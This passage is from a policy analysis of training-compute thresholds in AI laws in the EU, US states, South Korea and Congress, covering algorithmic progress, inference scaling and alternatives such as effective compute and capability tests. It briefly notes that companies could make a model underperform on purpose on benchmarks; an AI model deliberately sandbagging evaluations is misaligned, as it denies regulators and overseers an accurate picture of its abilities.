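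Pre-training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold of 10^25. If reinforcement learning, synthetic data and the specialist models that DeepSeek distilled into the model added more than about 3 percent, the total would exceed the threshold.

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute. They argued that scaling laws describe pre-training compute, that post-training usually adds only about 1 percent, and that many companies may fine-tune the same model, which makes repeated counting impractical. The argument that post-training adds little has become much weaker since 2024, because developers now spend far more compute on reinforcement learning. Repeated counting is still a practical problem. The Commission's guidelines deal with this by generally treating a company that modifies someone else's model as a new provider only if the modification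 uses more than a third of the original training compute.

The American definitions include the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial changes but, unlike the European method, don't mention synthetic data. If a developer uses 7 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training, 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 2 × 10^25 to generate training data, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 by the European method. Without the synthetic data, the total is 9 × 10^25, which is below the American threshold.

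None of these rules counts inference compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the EU Act's threshold and the revoked US order both leave it out. A model can therefore become more capable by reasoning for longer without crossing a threshold.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Counting integer operations stops a developer from avoiding the law by training with integer arithmetic instead of floating-point.

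Developers that cross the threshold mainly face disclosure requirements. They must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If a developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, the developer must also publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. A start-up with $100 million in revenue and a training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP would have the reporting duties but would not need a framework.

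TechBriefly's *California enacts Transparency in Frontier AI Act SB 53* (2025) reports that the law strengthens whistleblower protections and lets the state attorney general seek civil penalties. SB 53 does not require developers to get approval before releasing a model.

California's legislature would have to pass a new law to change the 10^26 figure. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend changes, but it can't make them itself. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

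New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, according to Tam's *United States*, a legal guide for AI developers and their business partners. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered some models distilled from a frontier model, even if their own training took much less compute. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law close to California's, with the same 10^26 compute threshold and $500 million revenue test. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. As in California, the compute threshold is in the statute, so changing it takes legislation.

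More states are adding requirements. Tam reports that Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, while Connecticut has a narrower law on whistleblowers and internal reporting of risks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus around publishing and following safety frameworks.

The federal government could still weaken the state laws. A December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the California and New York rules stand unless a court or Congress overrides them.

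### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires developers of high-performance AI systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a process for managing safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. An enforcement decree, rather than the Act itself, sets the threshold for these duties at 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute.

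A system must exceed that number and also meet further criteria from the ministry. The government can amend the decree without a vote in the National Assembly, so it could change the threshold faster than California or New York could.

### Bills in the US Congress

Congress is considering three major proposals on frontier AI. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

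The FRONTIER Act has the clearest definition. The July version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses 10^26 operations and includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It then divides developers into three groups by revenue and spending on AI development over the previous 36 months:

| Group | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
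| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Transparency and incident reports |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also a public safety framework and yearly independent audits |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

OpenAI would easily meet the spending threshold for the top group, since its research compute alone cost about $14 billion in 2024 and 2025. The outside organisation would assess whether a developer's safety measures were adequate, while the yearly audit would check whether the developer followed its own framework.

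A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would review the compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years. Under the bill, the official would have to consider advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency, but could only raise the thresholds. If better methods made it possible to train a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the official could not lower the compute threshold to include it. Raising the threshold would help if models just above it turned out to pose little risk.

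Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's original sponsors, released an outline of a revised version on 19 November. The revision would let states keep stronger laws, which the July text would have partly blocked. Broadband Breakfast reported ten days later that the revision's full text was still not public, so it may not keep the July definition.

The other two proposals would impose stricter requirements on covered models. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Under the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months.

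It is less clear which models these two proposals would cover. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' announcement of the SAFE AI Act's outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), refers to "frontier models" without giving a compute figure, and Hashim and colleagues don't give one for either proposal. The definition matters more here than in California because a covered model could face a delayed release instead of extra paperwork.

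According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow or to limit "inputs to the development of frontier models". If those inputs include compute, the government could limit compute to slow development, as well as using it to choose which models to examine.

A fourth bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, sets its threshold in dollars instead of operations. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it covers systems whose training compute would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. If a company offers such a system to others, the bill applies only if the company also earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security could order a covered system slowed or shut down after a serious incident.

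At $2 an hour for an H100, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, so the cost test is currently close to the 10^26 used elsewhere. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million will buy more FLOP, so the bill's compute threshold will rise without any decision by Congress or a regulator. The revenue test creates another gap, because a newly released system could be very capable before it has earned $500 million.

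## What does algorithmic progress do to a fixed compute threshold?

Almost all of these laws name a fixed number of operations, while the number of operations needed for a given capability keeps falling. An ability that first appears in a model above the threshold will therefore come within reach of developers below it. The time this takes is:

years = ln(C₀/T) / ln(g)

C₀ is the training compute an ability needs when it first appears, T is the threshold, and g is the factor by which the compute needed falls each year. Suppose a dangerous ability first needs 10^26 FLOP. The table shows when 10^25 FLOP would be enough, at several published rates of progress.

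| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 10× | 1 year | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| 16× | 10 months | 2.4 × 10^22 |
| 60× | 7 months | 4.6 × 10^20 |

Developers' budgets grow in the meantime. In the next example, which uses invented numbers, the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and the compute needed for the ability falls by two-thirds each year. A follower starts far behind the leaders but quadruples its training compute every year.

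| Year | Compute the ability needs | Follower's largest run | Can the follower build it? | Does the law apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 2.0 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 8.0 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.2 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

In year 2, the follower can build the dangerous model, but the law doesn't cover it. The law applies in year 3, but if the leaders started at 5 × 10^26 FLOP and also quadrupled their compute each year, their largest run is 250 times the follower's. A company that stayed at 2 × 10^24 FLOP would be able to build the dangerous model after about three and a half years without ever crossing the threshold.

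A fixed threshold can therefore miss capable models while covering models far behind the frontier. This has already happened under the EU's 10^25 threshold. Epoch AI's list of models above that level includes GPT-4, from 2023, and a model from the Saudi oil company Aramco. It doesn't include DeepSeek's R1, which used less than half that much compute but is much better than GPT-4 at mathematics and science.

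### Who gets an ability first, and who gets it later

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain this with a simple model based on money:

performance = f_a(f_h(i))

The function f_h converts a developer's spending on training compute, i, into operations, and f_a converts those operations into performance. Cheaper chips improve f_h, and better methods improve f_a. Training a model to classify images with 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

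Algorithmic improvements have two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that developers, including the richest, get more performance from a given budget over time.

Suppose a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs $140 million. Pilz and colleagues report that AI chips' computing power per dollar doubled about every two years. If that continues, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance threefold each year, the same performance will cost about $1.8 million after three years, 76 times less. A developer that still spends $140 million will get performance that would have required 7.6 × 10^27 FLOP and $10.7 billion with the original methods and chip prices.

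The biggest spenders usually discover new abilities first, including dangerous ones, and others reproduce them later. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the biggest spenders can deal with the most severe risks, at least for a time. How long this works depends partly on what those spenders do. If one publishes its model's parameters, others get the ability without training anything. If it tells governments what it has found, there may be time to prepare before the ability spreads. A company could also use its best model to find and fix software weaknesses before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. In biology, however, attackers may keep the advantage even when defenders have better models.

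The leaders don't keep their advantage on every task. Software that reads handwritten digits has been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so extra compute adds almost nothing and small developers can catch up. This matters for thresholds if a dangerous task has a similar ceiling, because the largest models would then be no more dangerous than many smaller ones.

### Should the threshold go down or up?

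The access effect is a reason to lower a threshold, but growing budgets are a reason to raise it, because otherwise it covers more and more developers. If the compute needed for an ability fell threefold a year, a regulator that started at 10^26 FLOP and wanted to follow that ability as it spread would have to lower the threshold to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP after three years. A regulator that wanted to cover only the leaders would have to raise it in line with the largest training runs. With fivefold annual growth in those runs, it would reach 1.25 × 10^28 FLOP over the same period, more than 3,000 times the lowered threshold.

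Heim and Koessler describe this dilemma without claiming to resolve it. Lowering the threshold keeps known abilities covered, but it also brings in developers with less money, who would find the duties harder to meet, and gives the regulator more models to oversee. They would raise the threshold if experience showed that models just above it posed little risk. The right level also depends on factors other than compute, such as how many people want to misuse AI and how well society can cope with an attack. For example, if software companies have already fixed the weaknesses that an AI model could find in year 0, the threshold may not need to fall as that ability comes to require less compute.

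The choice therefore depends on the harm a law is meant to prevent. If the concern is unknown abilities, the threshold should rise with the frontier, where those abilities will probably appear first. Raising it is unsafe when the concern is biological weapons, because a model that helps to make one is still dangerous after better models exist. The FRONTIER Act's July text lets the regulator raise the threshold but not lower it, which suits a law about unknown abilities much better than one about biological weapons.

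### How many models will the thresholds cover?

In *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (March 2024), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, projected that developers could be training the best models with about 1,000 times GPT-4's compute by the late 2020s or early 2030s. Effective compute, which also accounts for better methods, would be about a million times GPT-4's.

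Scharre's two figures imply that he expected methods to contribute a factor of 1,000. Spread over the seven years from 2023 to 2030, that is about 2.7× a year, the same as the historical rate that Ho and colleagues estimated. At 10× a year, methods would contribute that factor in three years. Steady growth to Scharre's figure of 1,000 times GPT-4's compute by 2030 would have reached about 10 times by July 2025, but Grok 4, released that month, used about 24 times.

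Scharre projected the size of the largest runs, while Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts how many models will pass a given compute threshold. It projects the largest run from investment, chip prices and training time, then assumes other models will be spread below it much as they were in the past. Its three scenarios differ in how much developers invest, how many models they release and how many of those are close to the largest.

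| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | Models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | About 80 | 528 |

Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to either raise their thresholds or deal with a large number of models. The forecast covers only notable models, such as those that are highly cited or set a record, and it counts all versions of a base model, such as DeepSeek-V3 and R1, as one. A law that treated each version separately would cover more models.

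The best actual count is Epoch AI's list, whose latest models date from mid-2025. It lists 33 models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and Epoch AI could not rule out another 22. Only two of the 33 have estimates above 10^26 FLOP: Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Grok 4 has since exceeded 10^26 FLOP, and GPT-6 Astra almost certainly has too. Its 100,000 GPUs would have performed about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days even if each was only as fast as an H100 running at 40 percent of its peak.

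These few cases can't show whether the median forecast is right, because developers keep so many compute figures secret. But most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, three times GPT-4's compute, so the conservative scenario for 2027 looks at least as plausible as the median.

Algorithmic progress also makes training compute harder to estimate. When a developer publishes nothing about a training run, Epoch AI often infers the compute from benchmark scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2. This works only if the model is about as efficient as the models used for comparison. Epoch AI gave no figure for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro because better algorithms would probably have made the inferred compute too high. A regulator can demand the real figures, but it first has to suspect that a model is above the threshold.

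The number of covered models is already a practical problem for the EU. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP in the following months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. The threshold was still 10^25 FLOP in December.

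### Hooker's case against thresholds

The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute thresholds were likely to fail. In a passage that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes, she calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and fixed thresholds "shortsighted". Her objections go beyond falling compute requirements, as she also doubts that more compute reliably means more risk and points out that much of a model's ability can come from what people do with it after training.

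Developers can get more capability without a large training run of their own. Ansari cites four methods that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging a trained model, and using unusually large amounts of inference compute.

Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker misrepresented some of the existing rules and overlooked the purpose of thresholds, which is to identify models that deserve a closer look. They also expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, leaving regulators time to adjust. Later evidence favours Hooker on this last point. Reasoning training alone improved results on mathematics and science benchmarks by roughly as much as a tenfold increase in compute would, and the European and American thresholds also differ by a factor of ten.

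*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that nearly every major AI regulation, in force or in draft, depends on the belief that larger pre-training runs are the main source of progress, and that recent events have undermined this belief. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pre-training compute as its example of how a proxy can go wrong, because reinforcement learning and inference compute have become more important. Both criticisms apply most strongly to rules that count only pre-training compute. The European and American definitions also count reinforcement learning, but not inference compute.

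### Ord's argument from inference compute

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, estimates how much difference that omission makes. In earlier research, multiplying inference compute by ten often improved performance as much as multiplying pre-training compute by between three and ten. Ord turns this into a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

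If each tenfold increase in inference compute is equivalent to raising training compute by a factor of 10^0.7, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute performs roughly like one trained with 10^27 FLOP (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8). Every threshold for the most capable models lies between those two figures, far above the first. With an exponent of 0.5, the low end of the research, the result is 10^26 FLOP. Ord thought that OpenAI's deep research tool, which is based on its o3 model, might already outperform a system pre-trained with that much compute.

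Ord also explains why this substitution has limits. Many techniques reach a plateau, after which more inference compute doesn't help, though developers keep raising that plateau. OpenAI demonstrated o3 using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model. Longer reasoning also helps most with tasks that take people a long time or have answers that are easy to check.

Cost also limits how much inference compute can make up for a model's small size. If an answer normally costs one cent, the same answer with 10,000 times the inference compute costs $100. A company couldn't offer that to everyone, but a criminal group or a government might pay it for a few important tasks. Inference compute therefore makes small models more dangerous than the threshold accounts for, though they won't necessarily match the best models, which can also reason for longer.

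Counting inference compute as well would not easily solve the problem. A model has one training total to compare with a threshold, but the amount of inference depends on the user and the task, so the same model could be above the threshold in one use and below it in another. Ord suggests a second, lower training threshold for models whose post-training lets them benefit from long reasoning, but accepts that this would make the rules more complicated and the boundaries less clear.

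### Does a filter have to be accurate?

Defenders of thresholds can accept most of this. Ansari argues that training compute misses a whole class of capable systems, but still calls thresholds a useful first filter. Heim and Koessler argued that a first filter only has to be roughly right.

This defence works better for harmless models that the threshold covers than for dangerous ones that it misses. The developer of a harmless model loses some time and money on tests that find little risk, but nobody has to test a dangerous model that falls below the threshold, so the later steps can't correct that mistake. A threshold that serves only as a first filter should therefore be set too low rather than too high. The EU's threshold is a tenth of the American ones, and the Commission can also designate a model below it, if it knows about the model.

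The burden of covering harmless models depends on what the law requires. A transparency report is cheap for a company that has spent $140 million on a training run. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal modelled on US aircraft certification, would impose a heavier burden by requiring developers to get the regulator's permission before training a model above the threshold and again before releasing it. One of the five major challenges it lists is that a compute threshold may fail to filter out safe models. The threshold's accuracy matters more when the duties are stricter, which makes a rough threshold harder to defend in a bill like the MONITOR Act.

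### How long will a threshold last?

The arithmetic at the start of the section assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. If gains grow with compute, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the biggest ones, thresholds last longer. Suppose a new method is eight times as efficient as the old one at 10^26 FLOP, but its advantage halves with each tenfold reduction in compute. A developer that wants only to match what the old method did with 10^26 FLOP will use a smaller run, where the advantage is smaller. It needs about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fivefold saving instead of an eightfold one. (These numbers are invented.)

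Some improvements, such as filtering web text, instead help most when compute is limited. Nobody has measured the combined effect of recent improvements between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, where most legal thresholds are. Scale dependence is a reason to doubt that the fastest rates of progress apply to smaller developers, but it isn't strong enough evidence for leaving a threshold unchanged.

Distillation shortens the time a compute threshold remains effective. Suppose it saves a follower a factor of five, in line with Ho's guess of several-fold. An ability that first needed 10^26 FLOP then needs 2 × 10^25 as soon as the follower can train on the stronger model's outputs. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, the compute needed falls below 10^25 FLOP after another eight months, instead of the 2.1 years it would take without distillation. The law still covers the stronger model, so a regulator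 that tests it properly will know which ability is about to spread, but will have much less time to act.

AI-driven research could have a larger effect. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) works through Anthropic's notion of doubling the rate of progress, which means fitting two years of normal progress into one. If compute and methods each normally improve threefold a year, effective compute grows 9-fold a year. At double the rate, it grows 81-fold in a year. If compute still grows only threefold, methods have to improve 27-fold. At that pace, an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP would need only 10^25 FLOP about eight months later.

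This is no longer purely hypothetical, because METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before. But a method that stays secret doesn't lower the compute that other developers need, and Pilz and colleagues point out that secret methods widen the leaders' advantage. At first, faster research at Anthropic would mostly produce better models at the frontier. It would weaken compute thresholds for everyone only as the methods leaked, other developers rediscovered them, or followers trained on the resulting models' outputs.

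### When small clusters are enough

Eventually, training a model with a given ability may take so little compute that nobody can monitor it. Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that progress in hardware and software would erode many forms of compute governance. Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* examines how this would affect an international ban on training above a set amount of compute, with all large clusters of AI chips kept in monitored data centres. The ban works only if training a dangerous model takes a large cluster and models trained below the limit are safe. Better methods make both conditions less likely to hold. Governments can lower the limit in response, but they would also have to find and monitor ever smaller clusters. Barnett thinks compute-based control would probably be infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a dangerous model.

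The strictest proposal compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require licensing or monitoring for clusters larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s. At 40 percent of peak speed, 16 H100s perform about 2 × 10^23 operations in a year and cost about $280,000 to rent for that time. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 each year, a year of training on 16 H100s would be enough in 5.6 years for an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP today. At a factor of 10 each year, that point would come in 2.7 years. Several owners could get there sooner by linking their clusters over the internet, if distributed training techniques keep improving.

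Transparency laws like California's don't depend on finding every chip, and Barnett accepts that comprehensive monitoring may not be relevant to them. But these laws would stop covering the ability long before it could be trained on a 16-chip cluster.

Once someone has trained a dangerous model, the size of the training cluster hardly matters. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. The parameters of the largest open models fit in about a terabyte, which anyone can copy onto an ordinary hard drive, and no government can verify that another has deleted every copy. Barnett therefore argues for preventing the training. He thinks governments would probably also have to restrict research into more efficient methods to keep prevention possible for more than a few months. Few people can advance the frontier, so they are easier to track, but such restrictions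 would be far less effective once AI could do the research.

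## What could update or replace a compute threshold?

Lawmakers can keep a compute threshold and change the number as methods improve, or they can choose which developers to regulate by some other measure. To compare the options, suppose a company called Larch has excellent researchers, modest training compute and heavy use of inference. (Larch and its numbers are invented.)

- It trains its best model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, including post-training and synthetic data. The largest training run in the world uses 10^27.
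- Its methods are three times as efficient as its rivals', and theirs are nine times as efficient as the methods of 2024.
- On hard problems, its model uses 100 times the usual inference compute.
- It spends $300 million a year on researchers and experiments. It spends another $500 million on running its models, half for customers and half for AI agents that help with its research.
- It has $250 million in yearly revenue and 2,000 business customers in the EU.

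By Ord's rule of thumb, using 100 times as much inference compute improves performance about as much as using 25 times as much training compute. On hard problems, Larch's model would therefore match a rival's model trained with about 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP and run with the normal amount of inference compute.

| Test | Example of a line | Larch's figure | Does it cover Larch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 6 × 10^24 | No |
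| Scheduled revision | 10^25 FLOP, divided by 3 each year | 6 × 10^24 | Yes, after one year |
| Relative to the largest model | A tenth of the largest run, or 10^26 FLOP | 6 × 10^24 | No |
| Effective compute | 10^26 FLOP by 2024 methods | 1.6 × 10^26 | Yes, if the regulator can measure Larch's own efficiency |
| Capability | 50% on a test of a dangerous ability | 20% with short reasoning, 70% with long | Yes, if the test allows long reasoning |
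| Users | 10,000 business users in the EU | 2,000 | No |
| Revenue | $500 million a year | $250 million | No |
| Research spending | $1 billion a year | $300 million to $550 million | No |
| Total inference compute | 10^26 FLOP a year | Over 10^26 | Yes |

### Changing the number on a schedule

The simplest fix is to give a regulator the power to change the threshold, as the EU has done. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators check at least every couple of months whether a threshold needs changing. Changing it takes little extra work, since developers keep measuring the same thing.

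But a regulator with the power to revise a threshold may not use it, and the EU still hasn't changed its own. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted the EU to raise its threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. The Commission planned to brief governments that September. In October its research arm published six reports on regulating general-purpose models, including one on compute thresholds, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported, based on an internal note, that the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold.

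A law could avoid such delays by changing the threshold automatically, for example by dividing it by three every year to follow algorithmic progress. But the right rate is hard to choose. If the compute needed for a given capability fell tenfold a year, the threshold would be 37 times too high after three years. If the law assumed a tenfold fall and the true rate was threefold, a threshold that started at 10^25 FLOP would be 37 times too low after three years and would cover training runs that cost about $14,000.

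Frequent changes also make it harder for developers to predict their duties, because they plan training runs months ahead and data centres years ahead. A published schedule is easier to plan around than revisions at a regulator's discretion. A law could also apply whichever threshold was in force when a training run began. Neither fix accounts for what a model gains at inference. A lower threshold would cover Larch because its training run was big enough, but the regulator would still have no measure of how much the model gains from long reasoning.

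### A line that moves with the largest model

A threshold can also rise automatically with the frontier, as Kumar and Manning (2025) describe in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. Every three months, a regulator would identify the existing model trained with the most compute. Any model trained over the next three months with at least a tenth as much compute would face extra reporting duties.

The main attraction of a threshold set relative to the largest model is that it would cover a manageable number of models. Kumar and Manning forecast that a median of 14 to 16 new models a year would fall within a factor of ten of the largest between 2025 and 2028, with a 90 percent interval of roughly 6 to 35. For fixed thresholds, their median forecast is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. These totals are cumulative, but the medians still imply about 48 new models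 above 10^25 and 34 above 10^26 in 2028 alone.

The steady forecast results largely from its assumptions. Kumar and Manning project the total compute available for training and divide it among models according to their size relative to the largest, using the same pattern every year. The actual number of models within a factor of ten of the largest was less steady, at 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023.

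A relative threshold also makes one company's duties depend on another company's confidential information. A developer can't work out whether its model is within a factor of ten of the largest unless someone discloses the largest model's size. A regulator could collect the figures in confidence and publish only the threshold, but anyone could then multiply it by ten to get the largest model's size. Rounding the published threshold would hide some of the detail.

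More seriously, models can drop out of coverage without becoming any safer. If the largest run grows from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, the threshold rises from 10^25 to 10^26, and a new model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP is no longer covered. Kumar and Manning accept that the choice between a fixed and a relative threshold depends on whether risk comes from a model's absolute compute or from its position relative to the frontier. A law could combine a relative threshold for unknown abilities with a fixed one for abilities already known to be dangerous. Larch would fall far below the relative threshold because its efficiency and long reasoning don't count towards it.

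### A line in effective compute

A threshold based on effective compute would account for the work of Larch's researchers. Larch's methods are 27 times as efficient as those of 2024, so its 6 × 10^24 FLOP would count as about 1.6 × 10^26, above a threshold of 10^26. The threshold could stay the same for years, because each improvement in methods would raise a model's effective compute.

However, someone has to measure Larch's factor of 27. A regulator could more easily apply one average factor to the whole industry, but with the industry's factor of nine, Larch's model has an effective compute of only 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP and falls below the threshold. An average therefore misses companies whose researchers are unusually good. The average is also very uncertain. Ho's 80 percent interval for yearly progress runs from 2× to 50×, so after one year a model trained with 10^25 FLOP could have an effective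 compute anywhere from 2 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Measuring Larch's own efficiency means comparing its model's performance with that of older models. Heim and Koessler point out that researchers don't agree on which performance measure to use or when in a model's development to apply it. If the measure is a benchmark, companies can pick a favourable one or make a model underperform on purpose. Checking the result could also require access to a company's secret methods.

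Heim and Koessler therefore advise regulators not to use effective compute yet, although they consider it promising. They think it is more useful inside companies, which have the data to compare their own models and can use the measure to decide when a new model needs safety tests. If researchers agreed on a standard set of benchmarks, effective compute might become a standard statistic for AI, as GDP per person is for economies.

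### Testing what models can do

Capability tests measure the abilities that worry lawmakers, so they can detect gains from better data, algorithms and reasoning that training compute doesn't reflect. But the results depend on how testers run the model. Larch's model scores 20 percent and passes as safe when tested with short answers, and scores 70 percent when tested with the reasoning its customers get.

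Such differences give developers a lot to dispute. Small changes in the wording of a question can change a model's results, and Heim and Koessler note that proving a model lacks an ability is especially hard. Tests also come late, since they can only be run once a model is at least partly trained.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) adds the objection that if finding a dangerous ability brings a company under regulation, the company has a reason not to look for it. Failing to look would be particularly harmful now, because the public relies on developers for much of what it knows about the risks.

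A law can remove most of that incentive by making the tests compulsory for every developer above some simpler threshold. Outside testers could run them with realistic amounts of inference compute. Testing would still come late, but regulators could require it during training and again before a company uses the model internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) suggests also reassessing models after events such as a pattern of reported incidents or use in a new high-stakes application.

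A capability threshold can also rise as the best models improve. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. Larch would probably meet that definition. But like a relative compute threshold, the definition stops covering a dangerous model once that model falls too far behind.

Whatever test the government uses, developers need to know what it is. According to the advocacy group ARI (2026), the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models based on unspecified criteria. Developers can't prepare for a test like that or show that the government applied it wrongly.

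### Counting users

The EU's AI Act lists a model's reach among the criteria for designating it as a systemic risk. It presumes high reach if a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The test takes little effort to apply because companies already count their customers. Wide use also increases the potential for harm, since a fault affects more people and a larger user base is more likely to include someone who misuses the model.

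However, we can learn very little from a user count about why AI is improving. A weak but popular chatbot would pass 10,000 business users long before Larch did. Heim and Koessler also note that the number of users may be unrelated to risks that arise before release, such as theft of the model. A developer that lets anyone download its model may not know how many people use it.

Researchers disagree about how easy usage is to measure. Heim and Koessler rate the number of users as easy to measure, while *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) says that usage statistics can measure risk well but may be hard to collect. They may disagree because they are counting different things. A list of accounts is easy to produce but doesn't show what people do with the model. User numbers are most useful as an additional test after release, for models whose failure would affect many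 people.

### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose choosing which companies to regulate and then covering all their risky activities. Their sample rule applies to any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They say lawmakers could choose a different amount, count only spending on compute, or combine the two kinds of spending.

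They compare AI companies with banks. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a drug usually stays as safe as it was when it left the factory. Similarly, some risks at an AI company have little to do with any single model. A foreign government might steal a valuable algorithm, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Many small models working together could also be dangerous, even if none of them crossed a compute threshold.

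Regulating companies also avoids some questions about counting compute. Under a compute threshold, regulators must decide whether repeated work counts twice when a training run fails and the developer restarts it from an earlier point. They must also decide whether a small model is covered if it uses a more efficient design that a covered model produced. Developers update their models so often that it can be unclear when one counts as new. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that covered companies could instead report on all their models at regular intervals.

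Spending reflects more of the drivers of progress than training compute does, because it includes researchers' pay, data and experiments. But it doesn't measure how good these things are. Larch's excellent researchers let it do more with less money, so its spending stays well below $1 billion.

Z.ai's models have been only about six months behind the frontier, but its research compute budget was $216 million in Denain and Wu's data. That figure excludes staff costs, and Z.ai has probably increased its spending since then, but a $1 billion threshold could still miss companies like it.

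Lowering the threshold would make accounting more important. If it were $500 million, Larch's status would depend on how it classifies the $250 million it spends on running research agents. Its total is $550 million if it counts this as research, so the law would apply, but only $300 million if it records the money as an ordinary operating cost. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that loose rules let developers leave out large parts of their work, such as repeated computation or abandoned versions of a model. It recommends counting these, along with data preparation and the teacher models used for distillation.

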